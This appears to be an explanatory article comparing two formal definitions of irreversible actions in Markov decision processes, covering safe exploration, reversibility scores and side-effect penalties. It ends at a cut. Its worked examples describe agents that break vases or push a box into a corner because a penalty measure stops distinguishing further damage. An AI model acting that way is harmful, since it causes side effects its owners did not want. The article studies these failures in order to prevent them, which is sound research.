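# Two definitions of an irreversible action: losing the way back and losing reachable states

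## The two definitions and the model behind them

In everyday speech, an irreversible action is one that nobody can undo. People who design and study artificial agents want to compute which actions are irreversible, so they use two more exact definitions. Under the first, an action is irreversible if the agent can no longer return to the state it was in before acting. Under the second, an action is irreversible to the extent that it reduces the set of states the agent can still reach.

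A room with two vases illustrates both definitions. The agent can break either vase but can't mend them. There are four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. At the start, the agent can reach all four, counting the one it is in. After it breaks the first vase, it can no longer return to the state with both intact or reach the state with only the second broken. It can reach only its current state and the one with both broken.

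So one blow made it impossible to return to the start and cut the number of reachable situations from four to two. The *return-to-start definition* covers the first effect, and the *reachable-set definition* covers the second.

The definition based on losing the way back came first in work on learning agents. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases safe learning on an agent's ability to return to a home state. Its example is a robot helicopter that must be able to land whenever its owner ends the experiment. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), a test suite from Apple for robots that learn without a human to reset them, still uses this idea. It counts a state as irreversible when no sequence of available actions leads back to the conditions in which the task began, as when an object is pushed off a table or grains are scattered too widely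 to collect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), written at DeepMind, introduced the proposal to look at all the states an agent loses, along with the example of the two vases.

### States, actions and policies

Both definitions rest on the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. The tutorial *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes an MDP as a finite set of states, including an initial state; a finite set of actions, not all of which are available in every state; and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and available action. The usual definition also includes a reward for each action in each state, but we can set rewards aside for now because they don't affect which states an agent can reach.

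"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state must therefore include anything that affects what can happen next. For the vases, their condition is enough. If the agent had to walk from one vase to the other, the state would also need to include the agent's position.

Krakovna and colleagues use four numbered states. In state 1 both vases are intact, in state 2 the first is broken, in state 3 the second is broken, and in state 4 both are broken. From state 1, breaking the first vase leads to state 2 and breaking the second leads to state 3. From state 2 or 3, breaking the remaining vase leads to state 4. The agent can also do nothing, which leaves the state unchanged. Every transition has probability 1. The agent cannot mend a vase, which the model represents only by having no transition from fewer intact vases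 to more.

A path is a sequence of states and actions in which every step has a probability above zero, for example: state 1, break the first vase, state 2, break the second vase, state 4. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. (The tutorial also allows policies that consult the whole path so far, or that choose at random. For getting to a given state in a finite MDP these extras bring no advantage.)

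### What the agent can reach

The reachable set of a state contains that state and every state the agent can get to from it. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines such sets for an agent that follows a given policy, and the same procedure gives the full reachable set if every action is permitted. The procedure starts with the state itself and adds every state to which a permitted action may lead. It then does the same for the newly added states, and stops when a round adds nothing. From state 1, the first round adds states 2 and 3, the second adds state 4, and the third adds nothing.

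| State | Vases | Reachable set | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both intact | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 2 | first broken | 2, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | second broken | 3, 4 | 2 |
| 4 | both broken | 4 | 1 |

A reachable set contains every state the agent could reach, whether or not it ever does. State 4 is in the reachable set of state 1 even if the agent's policy is to leave the vases alone, so that it never gets there. The agent also can't always visit the whole set in one trip. States 2 and 3 are both reachable from state 1, but going to either one rules out the other.

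With *n* vases the model has 2ⁿ states, and after *k* breakages 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them are still reachable. The first breakage therefore makes half of the states unreachable, however many vases there are.

At the opposite extreme, some models have no irreversible actions. Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other under some policy or, informally, if any mistake can be forgiven eventually. In an ergodic MDP, the agent can always return to an earlier state, and every state remains reachable. Neither definition therefore classifies any action as irreversible, provided delay does not matter. Many learning algorithms assume ergodicity, but Moldovan and Abbeel point out that most physical systems break long before an agent has explored them, so the assumption fails in just the cases where safety is a concern.

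In the vase model, a state is either reachable or it isn't. When an action's outcome depends on chance, a number between 0 and 1 describes reachability better, written R(x;y) for getting from state x to state y. Suppose a knock cracks a vase and the agent can try to mend it. The attempt makes the vase whole again with probability 0.7 and breaks it permanently with probability 0.3. The reachability of the whole vase from the cracked one is then 0.7, which accounts for the chance that the attempt fails.

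Reachability is measured under the best policy for reaching the target. An agent that never attempts the repair has no chance of a whole vase, but the reachability is still 0.7 because it doesn't depend on the policy the agent follows. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) gives the standard definition of this quantity, called maximal reachability probability, as the highest probability of ever reaching the target under any policy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the same quantity with an optional cap on the number of steps. Krakovna and colleagues also use a version in which a state's reachability is lower the longer it takes to reach. In every version without a cap, the reachable set is exactly the states whose reachability is above zero, so a state that the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching counts as reachable just as the agent's current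 state does.

"Reversible" has a different meaning in probability theory. A Markov chain, which is roughly an MDP without the choices, is reversible if it satisfies detailed balance. *Markov Stochastic Choice* (2024) explains this condition with a person whose eyes jump between products. In the long run, the eyes jump from one product to another as often as they jump the opposite way. This is different from being able to return, since a chain that cycles through three states in a fixed direction keeps returning to each of them but is not reversible in this sense.

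### Three questions inside one word

Outside the mathematics, people use "irreversible" loosely. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened 996 scientific articles and found 91 that used the idea substantively, of which 74.7% gave no definition. Some authors meant that no return is possible at all, as with extinction, while others meant no return within some period that matters to people. Researchers also generally regarded the changes they called irreversible as bad. Buhr and colleagues therefore describe irreversibility as a "thick" concept, the philosophers' term for one that both describes and evaluates. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, had earlier separated thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and considered whether each is purely descriptive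 or partly evaluative.

To understand the two definitions, it helps to ask separately whether a way back exists, how much has been lost, and whether the loss is bad.

Within a given model, whether a way back exists has a definite answer, but that answer depends on what the modeller includes in the states. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) observes that in one sense all losses are irreversible, because time is linear. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never have the afternoon back. The same is true in an MDP if the state includes the date and time. No state can then recur, so even doing nothing destroys the way back. The vase model avoids this only because its states don't include the time.

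The loss of reachable states is a matter of degree. Breaking one vase takes the agent from four reachable states to two, and breaking the other takes it from two to one. Breaking the first vase also removes the way back to state 1, so breaking the second makes no further difference under the return-to-start definition. Krakovna and colleagues object to that definition because it treats one broken vase and a hundred broken vases the same. Sunstein's article describes a similar concern as option value, the value of keeping choices open before knowing which ones will be wanted. Sunstein distinguishes this from a second kind of irreversible harm, the loss of something, such as a species, that differs in kind from anything that could replace it. Counting states measures a kind of flexibility, but it would be a poor measure of what is lost when a species goes extinct.

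Neither definition covers whether the loss is bad. Suppose the first vase is a museum piece and the second came free with a bunch of flowers. States 2 and 3 still have reachable sets of the same size, and neither leads back to state 1, so the model gives no basis for calling one loss worse than the other.

Some irreversible changes are wanted. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette. A 2023 thesis, *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of stirring cream into coffee, and adds that being unable to return need not matter if the new part of the model is as rewarding as the old. A perfect return can also do harm. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested ways of undoing what software agents do to files and databases. In one test, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row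 to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but also destroyed the other person's row.

On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna thought that a measure of this sort probably can't be useful without some reference to what people value. One example discussed was an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody cares if the water is ordinary, but somebody might if it is special, and the difference depends on what people want. Krakovna did not regard this as a fatal problem, because human preferences can be included through the weights on different options or the way the model describes the world. Somebody then has to supply those preferences from outside.

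### Forbidden, charged for, or put to a human

The choice of definition matters in practice because designers prohibit or penalize actions that count as irreversible. Moldovan and Abbeel take the strictest approach, prohibiting every policy that would leave the agent with less than a user-set probability of getting home. Krakovna and colleagues find a flat ban too rigid for general use because an agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can never make the omelette, however much its owner wants one. They instead subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, so that a large enough benefit can outweigh it. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also builds a penalty into the learning process, based on a running estimate of how reversible the agent's steps are.

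A third rule, to stop and ask, has become common for agents that book flights and edit files. Canonaco and colleagues describe a shopping agent that may put an item in the cart freely, because removing it is easy, but may need approval before it places an order that only an expensive return could undo. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) give each proposed action a reversibility score between 0 and 1. In their main experiments the system refused anything below 0.80, and another setting asks the user to confirm. They note that the score measures how recoverable an action is, not whether it is safe. Waghmare and Sufi likewise distinguish reversibility from severity, because an action that someone can remedy later may still do serious harm in the meantime.

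Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 to R4, and by default their system asks for approval from R2 upwards. In their draft ratings of 536 software tools, 172 are R2 or higher. When one of them reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI system, the approved rating matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools, and most of the others were rated higher than in the draft. Part of the disagreement was over who has to be able to carry out the recovery and whether it matters that an outsider may have seen the change. These are disagreements about what "undo" means, and how they are resolved determines how often the agent has to stop for approval.

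The two definitions give different results if the agent has already broken one of the vases by accident. The agent can no longer return to state 1, so a rule that protects only the way back to that state doesn't penalize breaking the second vase. A rule that penalizes losing reachable states still does, because breaking the second vase reduces the number of reachable states from two to one.

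## Irreversibility as losing the way back

Krakovna and colleagues turn the loss of a way back into a number. If b is the comparison state and x is the state the agent is in now, the *unreachability* of b from x is

1 − R(x;b)

With undiscounted reachability, unreachability is 0 if the best policy is certain to get the agent back and 1 if no policy ever can. In the vase model, the state with both vases intact has unreachability 1 from each of the other three states. The agent can mend the cracked vase with probability 0.7, so the unreachability of the whole vase is 0.3.

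Unreachability compares two states. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, apply the same idea to an action. Their *degree of reversibility*, φ(s,a), is the highest probability, over all policies, that the agent sees state s again after taking action a there. It equals the reachability of s from each possible next state, weighted by how likely that next state is:

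φ(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) · R(s′;s)

Suppose a knock leaves a vase whole half the time and cracks it half the time. The degree of reversibility of the knock is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

Grinsztajn and colleagues call an action reversible only if φ is exactly 1 and irreversible only if φ is exactly 0, so the knock is neither. In a deterministic model every action is one or the other, because either some sequence of actions leads back or none does. When outcomes depend on chance, φ can also lie between 0 and 1. An action that smashes the vase 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise leaves it alone has φ = 0.001, so it does not count as irreversible. Anyone who wants to stop an agent from taking such actions therefore has to choose a cut-off. In one experiment, Grinsztajn and colleagues blocked every action whose estimated reversibility was below 0.2, using estimates learned from the order in which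 events occur. They warn that a low threshold may let irreversible actions through, while a high one may keep the agent from learning its task.

The measure also doesn't depend on how many steps it takes to undo an action. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a box pushed against a wall is often stuck permanently. Grinsztajn and colleagues show a layout where the player can undo such a push, but only by going around and pushing the box from other sides, which takes at least 17 moves. That push has φ = 1, the same as a step to the left that the player can undo with one step to the right. They also define a version with a limit on the number of steps, which can give the two actions different values.

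### Getting home without a reliable map

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. A robot exploring new ground doesn't know them, and Moldovan and Abbeel address this case. They give the agent a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each MDP that might be the true one. Ergodicity now requires, for any two states, a single policy that gets the agent from one to the other with probability 1, whichever of the possible MDPs is true. Even a careful helicopter pilot can't meet that standard, because there is always a tiny risk that a gust will cause a crash.

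So they ask for less. The designer picks a home state h and a safety level δ, and imagines that the owner may recall the agent at a random time T. An exploring policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy π_r satisfies

E[ P_M(reach h from S_T under π_r) ] ≥ δ

Here M is the true model, about which the agent has only a belief, and S_T is the agent's state when the recall comes. The expectation is over both. In the main version, the recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step if it has not already come.

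Because the definition averages over recall times, a policy that eventually crashes the helicopter can still count as safe. Suppose the chance of recall is 1% per step, and a policy keeps the helicopter perfectly recoverable for 229 steps, then flies it into the ground on step 230. The recall comes before the crash with probability 1 − 0.99²³⁰, or just over 0.90, so the policy is 0.9-safe. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm makes a new plan after every step, so the agent need not follow the old plan to its end. But the guarantee also restarts with each plan, which lets small risks accumulate. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) warns against requiring only a high probability of safety at each step, because an agent that meets only that requirement will eventually do something dangerous over a long enough run. The paper instead requires a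 high probability of safety for the whole run.

The formula also requires a single return policy for all the models the agent considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel show why this is needed with a small counterexample. An agent at S can move to B, and the way back from B runs through either U or L. The agent considers two models equally likely. In one, U leads back and L is a dead end, and in the other the reverse is true.

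| Return policy | U leads home | L leads home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take U | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Take L | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best policy for each model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A way back exists in both models, so the unreachability of S from B is 0 whichever model is true. Yet an agent at B gets home only half the time, because it doesn't know which route to take, and tossing a coin doesn't help. The last row of the table describes an agent that already knows which model it is in. (The example depends on the wrong turning being final. If the agent could back out of a dead end, it would simply try both.)

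Whether the agent can return thus depends partly on what it knows, so the answer can change while the world stays the same. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's simulations, the agent moves over squares of different heights. It can always drop to a lower square but can climb only one level at a time. At first it refuses a move to the south-east because it knows of no return path. After seeing more of the map, it learns that the move had always been safe.

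Averaging the possible models into one and planning for that can also overstate the chance of getting back. Suppose a door on the way home is either always open or permanently jammed, with equal probability. The agent's chance of getting through is 0.5, however often it pushes. In the averaged model, each push has a 0.5 chance of opening the door, so the return looks certain if the agent keeps pushing.

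A list of safe states is also not enough. If a bridge has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing under the agent on each crossing, an agent that crosses once, waits, and returns when recalled survives both crossings with probability 0.81, which satisfies a safety level of 0.8. An agent that keeps crossing forever will eventually fall. Both agents use the same bridge, so the bridge itself is neither safe nor unsafe. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude from an example of this type that safety is a property of policies, because it depends on how often the agent visits a state as well as on which states it visits.

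Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their proof turns 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into the problem of getting home. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives such as "A or not-B or C", and solving it means deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. In the proof, each clause becomes a stage of the route home with three rooms, one per alternative, and the agent can leave a room only if that room's alternative is true. The agent considers every assignment equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast general test for δ-safe policies would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for 3SAT. The difficulty comes from not knowing the model, since computing the best chance of return in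 a single known MDP is routine.

To get around this, the method computes a lower bound on the chance of return and requires that bound to be at least δ. Any policy that passes is δ-safe, but the test also rejects some safe policies. In one small example, the method calculates a 40% risk of getting stuck when the true risk is 20%.

The caution still helped in a simulation of a rover on a real patch of Martian terrain, 2 km by 1 km, where the rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. With no safety constraint, the rover promptly got stuck in a crater. At a safety level of 0.98, it learned about 2.4 times as much about the terrain (measured by the fall in its uncertainty) as it did with no constraint. At 0.90 it learned nearly 4 times as much, and at 0.70 about 11 times as much. A level of 1 was impossible to meet. A rover that planned with the averaged model at 0.98 did as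 badly as one with no constraint, so the problem in the jammed door example also arises in practice.

### The way back has to be safe as well

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds the requirement that the way back be safe. A route home over a slope that a rover is likely to roll down would not count. The agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Every state has a safety value, based, for example, on the steepness of the ground, which must stay above a threshold. The agent estimates the values of nearby states from noisy measurements, assuming that similar states have similar values.

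A new state must pass three tests before the agent enters it. The agent must be confident that the state is above the threshold. It must be able to reach the state from those it already counts as safe. It must also be able to return to those safe states along a path that stays above the threshold. Roderick and colleagues use the term "safe islands" for regions that fail only the last test, where the agent can stay without harm but has no safe way back. They extend the requirement to models with unknown random outcomes, and they require a return to an initial set of safe states and actions instead of one home state.

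Turchetta and colleagues also tested the method on simulated Martian terrain, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. Their algorithm explored over 80% of the ground that the rover could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return requirement soon got stuck in a spot with no safe move left. A version that required a way back but ignored the safety threshold treated every square as reachable, crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. The test covered only one landscape, but the comparison is useful because it removed one requirement at a time, and the rover failed in both cases.

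### Learning to undo

These methods suit models small enough to list. For robots with continuous movements, *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) has the agent learn its own way back. The agent alternates between training a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a *reset policy*, which tries to restore the starting conditions, for instance by getting a simulated runner back on its feet near where it began. Before the agent carries out an action proposed by the forward policy, it checks the value the reset policy assigns to that action. If the value is below a threshold, the agent makes an *early abort*, dropping the action and handing control to the reset policy.

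If the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, with no discount for delay, its value is the probability that the reset will succeed. This value is a learned counterpart to the degree of reversibility, but it depends on the policy the agent has learned so far rather than the best possible policy. A low value can mean that there is no way back or that the agent hasn't found one yet. The permitted region therefore grows as the agent gets better at undoing its actions.

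Even with early aborts, a person sometimes has to reset the robot by hand. The agent requests this after a set number of failed reset attempts. In a small grid world, raising the abort threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. In simulation, an arm pushing a puck reached the same reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets, and a runner on a cliff reached a higher reward with about a tenth as many.

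All these experiments ran in simulation, where the program can check exactly whether the agent is back at the start. Eysenbach and colleagues also name two weaknesses of the method. An agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed rescuing. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

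*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) later reduced the human's work by having the agent ask about only a few states in each record of its movements. If the agent can't get home from one state, it can't get home from any state it visits afterwards, because otherwise it could have gotten home from the first state by way of the later one. Each record therefore splits into a recoverable part followed by an unrecoverable part. To find the boundary, the agent asks a person about the middle of the record, then about the middle of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. A record of 1,000 steps takes about ten questions. The agent trains a detector on the answers and uses it to decide when to avoid a state and when to call for help. In simulated object handling, it needed around 100 interventions over 3 million steps of training, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

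### When outcomes have no probabilities

Researchers in automated planning often work with models that list an action's possible outcomes without their probabilities, so they can't compute φ. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) defines two grades of reversibility for such models.

An action is *weakly* reversible if, after each of its possible outcomes, there is some path back to the original state, even if that path depends on luck. An action is *strongly* reversible if some policy guarantees the return. Such a policy stops only at the original state and can still reach it from every state the agent enters along the way. The guarantee assumes fairness, meaning that if the agent keeps repeating an action, every possible outcome eventually occurs. Without fairness, a latch that sometimes fails to catch might fail every time.

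Their example is airing a room. One action opens the window and the door together. Trying to close the door may fail and leave it open, and closing the window may break the glass. Airing the room is then only weakly reversible, because the agent may manage to close both but may also break the window. Now suppose the window can break only in a draught, when the door is open. Airing the room is then strongly reversible from the state where both are shut, because the agent can keep pushing the door until it closes and then shut the window without risk.

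If every outcome has some fixed probability above zero, strong reversibility is the same as φ = 1, and weak reversibility means that the original state has a reachability above 0 from every outcome. The definitions of "irreversible" agree less closely. Med and colleagues call an action irreversible in a state if no policy offers a way back from all of its outcomes, so one outcome with no way back is enough. Suppose a window breaks one time in a thousand when it is closed, and no glazier is available. Closing it is irreversible on their definition, and its degree of reversibility is 0.999. Both descriptions are correct, but a safety rule about irreversible actions would have very different effects depending on which definition it used. Med and colleagues' definition suits cases where the rare outcome is a disaster, though a rule that used it would also forbid a lot of ordinary housework.

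An action is *universally* reversible if the agent can undo it after taking it in any state where it is available. It is *uniformly* reversible if a single policy undoes it in all the cases under consideration. Tossing a coin is universally but not uniformly reversible. If the coin showed heads before, the agent can toss until it shows heads again, and likewise for tails. But no single policy works for both cases, since it would have to stop at heads in one and keep tossing in the other. Loading a parcel into a van is both universally and uniformly reversible, even if loading and unloading sometimes fail, because the policy "if the parcel is in the van, unload it" always works.

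Uniform reversal fails for a more general reason when an action overwrites something regardless of what was there. For example, an action that turns a lamp on produces the same state whether the lamp was previously on or off. A policy based only on the present state can't restore the correct earlier state in both cases. Software that overwrites a file without keeping the old contents creates the same problem.

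Med and colleagues tested the actions in 20 benchmark planning problems and found that nearly every action they could show to be weakly reversible, in the universal and uniform sense, was also strongly reversible. Canonaco and colleagues did the same for 1,871 actions. They found weak reversals for 900 and guaranteed ones for 889 of those, although for 506 the policy they found relied on unlimited retries. Their tests left 813 actions unclassified. The benchmarks are artificial puzzles, so these proportions don't show how much ordinary work an agent could undo.

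### What one reachable home protects

Most of these methods only preserve the agent's ability to return to a single state or a small set of starting states, but in a deterministic model this also protects its access to many other states it might want to reach.

Suppose the agent started at h, is now at x, and can still get back to h. Let y be any state that was reachable from h. Some sequence of actions leads from x to h, and another leads from h to y. In a deterministic model each sequence works every time, so the agent can reach y from x by carrying out the first and then the second. Conversely, the agent came to x from h, so it could already have reached any state reachable from x by starting at h and passing through x. Exactly the same states are therefore reachable from h and from x.

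So even with a thousand reachable states, the designer only has to check after each action that the agent can return to its starting state, not that it can reach each of the others. Turchetta and colleagues prove a version in which the agent can travel between any two states it has cleared for exploration without leaving the safe ones. Roderick and colleagues apply the same reasoning to random outcomes. If the agent can get from the initial set to every safe state and back again with certainty, it can also get from any safe state to any other.

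This definition stops protecting against further damage once the agent can no longer return to its home state. By the fact behind Xie and colleagues' ten questions, the agent cannot regain a way back it has lost, so the home state's unreachability stays at 1 and, as with the second vase, further damage does not change it. In Xie and colleagues' method, a trapped agent receives the same lowest reward at every step, whatever it does. This is tolerable in a robotics laboratory, where someone soon puts the object back on the table and makes the home state reachable again. An agent with nobody to reset it goes on acting under a rule that no longer guides its choices.

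Unreachability can fail to guide even the first irreversible action if every available option is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box down, which is quicker but leaves it in a corner for good, or push it to the right and take a slightly longer path. After pushing it right, the agent could push it back, but would then be standing on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state either. Both pushes therefore have unreachability 1 and differ only in path length, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. It did so with all three comparison states tested, including the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped its last action, and at the best of eight penalty sizes from 0.1 to 300. The failure therefore comes from the measure, not from a badly chosen comparison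 state or a penalty that was too small.

### Eggs, omelettes and the size of the penalty

If an agent must always be able to return to its starting state, it can't make the omelette in Krakovna and colleagues' example, however large the reward, because it can't unbreak the eggs. Work on safe exploration mostly avoids this problem by assumption. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the agent can reset from at least one of the best outcomes of its task, and Xie and colleagues assume that the best policy stays among states from which the agent can return to the start. These assumptions are reasonable for a robot practising the same movement thousands of times, but not for tasks like cooking that require irreversible steps.

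Under the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues prefer, the agent receives at each step its task reward minus β times the unreachability, where β sets how heavily irreversibility counts. Suppose β is 2 and ten steps remain after the first egg breaks. If the comparison state is the starting state, its unreachability stays at 1, so the agent loses 2 points at each of those steps, or 20 in all. An omelette worth 50 points is still worth making, but a shortcut that saves 2 points of walking and breaks a vase in the hall is not worth taking, because it would bring the same 20-point penalty.

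The penalty lets the agent take irreversible actions that its task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, but only if β is chosen well. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values in each environment and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designer actually wanted, which the agent never saw. A designer who had that measure would hardly need the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues accept that a hard constraint, which has no β to set, works well for tasks where people know exactly what the agent must avoid.

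Even with a well-chosen β, the agent breaks the vase if it makes the omelette first. Once the eggs are broken, the penalty is 2 per step whether or not the vase is intact. Breaking the vase then adds no penalty and still saves 2 points of walking, so the agent goes around the vase on the way to the kitchen but walks through it on the way out.

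## Irreversibility as a loss of reachable states

Under the reachable-set definition, walking through the vase in the hall still counts as irreversible after the eggs are broken, because the agent can then no longer reach states in which the vase is whole.

### Flexibility in economics

Economists reached a similar idea by studying investment. Crabbé (1986), in *Options financières et opportunités intertemporelles d'investissement irréversible en incertitude*, describes an earlier decision as irreversible when it constrains later ones. Flooding a valley for a reservoir, for example, rules out any later decision to farm it. Crabbé credits the economist C. Henry with observing that any decision in a static model is irreversible by definition, since undoing it requires a later moment, which a static model does not have. Crabbé's typical case of complete irreversibility is a statistician who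 has been drawing successive samples and decides to stop, after which further samples can no longer affect the result.

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, define the flexibility that an irreversible decision uses up. They wanted to explain why people hold cash or put off investments they can't reverse, and they relate the value of flexibility to how much information a person expects to receive. Lafleur (2011), in *A Markovian State-Space Flexibility Framework Applied to Distributed-Payload Satellite Design Decisions*, sets out their definition. Each position has a set of positions the agent could move to next at a cost of at most α. One position is more flexible than another if, at every α, its set contains everything in the other's set, leaving aside the other position itself, which is included because staying put is free.

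Lafleur remarks that with an unlimited budget any two positions are equally flexible, because each can reach every position. That may be true of satellites, which somebody can always replace. In the two-vase model, however, the agent cannot repair a broken vase with any budget, so state 1 is always more flexible than state 2.

Comparing sets in this way often fails to rank them. With three vases, an agent that has broken only the first can still reach the state in which the first and third are broken, which an agent that has broken only the second can't reach. The second agent can still reach the state in which the second and third are broken, which the first can't, so neither set contains the other. Lafleur thinks this is right in principle, because a new requirement may call for exactly the positions that one design lacks.

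*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) offers an explanation of why people value options they may never use. It studies people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from that set later. The main assumption is that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets. Someone who is sure to order fish gains nothing when a restaurant adds steak to the menu. But a person may strictly prefer a menu with both dishes to a menu with only fish or only steak, and no fixed taste explains that. Kreps proves that people with such preferences choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

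### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' measure applies to any two states, even if neither reachable set contains the other, because it compares them one target state at a time. If b is the comparison state and x is the current state, the *relative reachability* is

RR(x;b) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(b;s) − R(x;s), 0)

S is the set of all states in the model, and |S| is their number. For each state s, R(b;s) is how well the agent could reach s from the comparison state, and R(x;s) is how well it can reach s now. The difference is positive if s has become harder to reach and negative if it has become easier. Taking the maximum of the difference and zero sets the gains to zero, so better access to one state can't offset the loss of another. Dividing the sum of the losses by |S| gives an average between 0 and 1.

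In the two-vase model without discounting, every reachability is 0 or 1, so the calculation is a matter of counting. The comparison state is state 1, in which both vases are intact.

| Target state s | R from state 1 | R from state 2 (first broken) | Loss | R from state 4 (both broken) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
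| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average loss | | | 1/2 | | 3/4 |

So the relative reachability is 1/2 after the first break and 3/4 after both.

One way to interpret these numbers comes from Kreps's example of the uncertain diner. Suppose someone will later ask the agent to bring about one of the four states, each equally likely. From state 1 the agent could meet any request, but from state 2 it could meet only half of them. In a deterministic model without discounting, relative reachability is the probability that the agent could have met the request from the comparison state but can't meet it now.

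The result depends on which states the modeller lists. Suppose the room also contains a third vase that was already broken at the start. The model then has eight states, but the agent could never reach more than four of them. Breaking the first vase still removes two, so the relative reachability falls from 2/4 to 2/8. The designer can correct for this with a larger β, the number that sets the size of the penalty, but values from different models are not directly comparable. Some additions leave the result at 1/2. For example, a lamp that the agent can freely switch on and off doubles both the number of states and the number lost.

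Relative reachability can stop the agent from breaking the vase in the hall after it has made its omelette. If states record only whether each egg and the vase are whole, β stays at 2, and the starting state is the comparison state, a one-egg omelette brings relative reachability to 1/2. Breaking the vase as well would raise it to 3/4, which adds 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 points to the penalty at every step. Over ten remaining steps, the added penalty is 5 points, more than the 2 points the agent saves by walking through the vase, so the agent goes around the vase.

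The outcome is worse with a three-egg omelette. Breaking the eggs alone brings relative reachability to 7/8, and breaking the vase too would raise it only to 15/16. The extra penalty for the vase is 0.125 points per step, or 1.25 points over ten steps, so the agent walks through the vase again.

### A hundred vases

The trouble with the three-egg omelette comes from the way the states multiply. Since k breakages leave 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ states reachable, the relative reachability, measured from the state with every vase intact, is

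(2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ) / 2ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

The total number of vases cancels out. The k-th breakage adds 2⁻ᵏ, half as much as the one before it.

| Vases broken, out of 100 | Relative reachability | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.9990 | 0.00098 |
| 100 | just under 1 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

On this measure, breaking a hundred vases is barely twice as bad as breaking one, though most people would say it is far worse. The last ninety vases together add less than 0.001 to the total.

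No single β fixes this. Suppose the agent is penalized once for each breakage, and breaking a vase saves it one point's worth of walking. Then β must exceed 2ᵏ to protect the k-th vase. The largest value Krakovna and colleagues tried was 300, which would protect the eighth vase (a penalty of 300/256, or about 1.2) but not the ninth (300/512, or about 0.6). Protecting the hundredth would require a β above 10³⁰, and the agent would then not break even the first vase for any reward a designer is likely to offer.

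Krakovna's slides *Measuring side effects* list "granularity" among the properties that a good measure should have, meaning that more disruption brings a higher penalty. Relative reachability has this property in the vase model because every breakage increases the penalty. But granularity doesn't set a minimum increase, so a rise of 8 × 10⁻³¹ satisfies it.

The measure works much better when an agent has to choose between a small first loss and a large one, as in the grid world with the box, where unreachability failed. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting state, but only the push into the corner removes every state in which the box is anywhere else. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent 50 points for reaching the goal and took away one for each move. Under a relative reachability penalty, the agent took the longer path and pushed the box to the right, and its results were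 near-optimal for all three comparison states. They tuned β the same way as for unreachability, so the improvement must come from counting the lost states. However, this result comes from a single small puzzle with one box.

### Losses, net change and all changes

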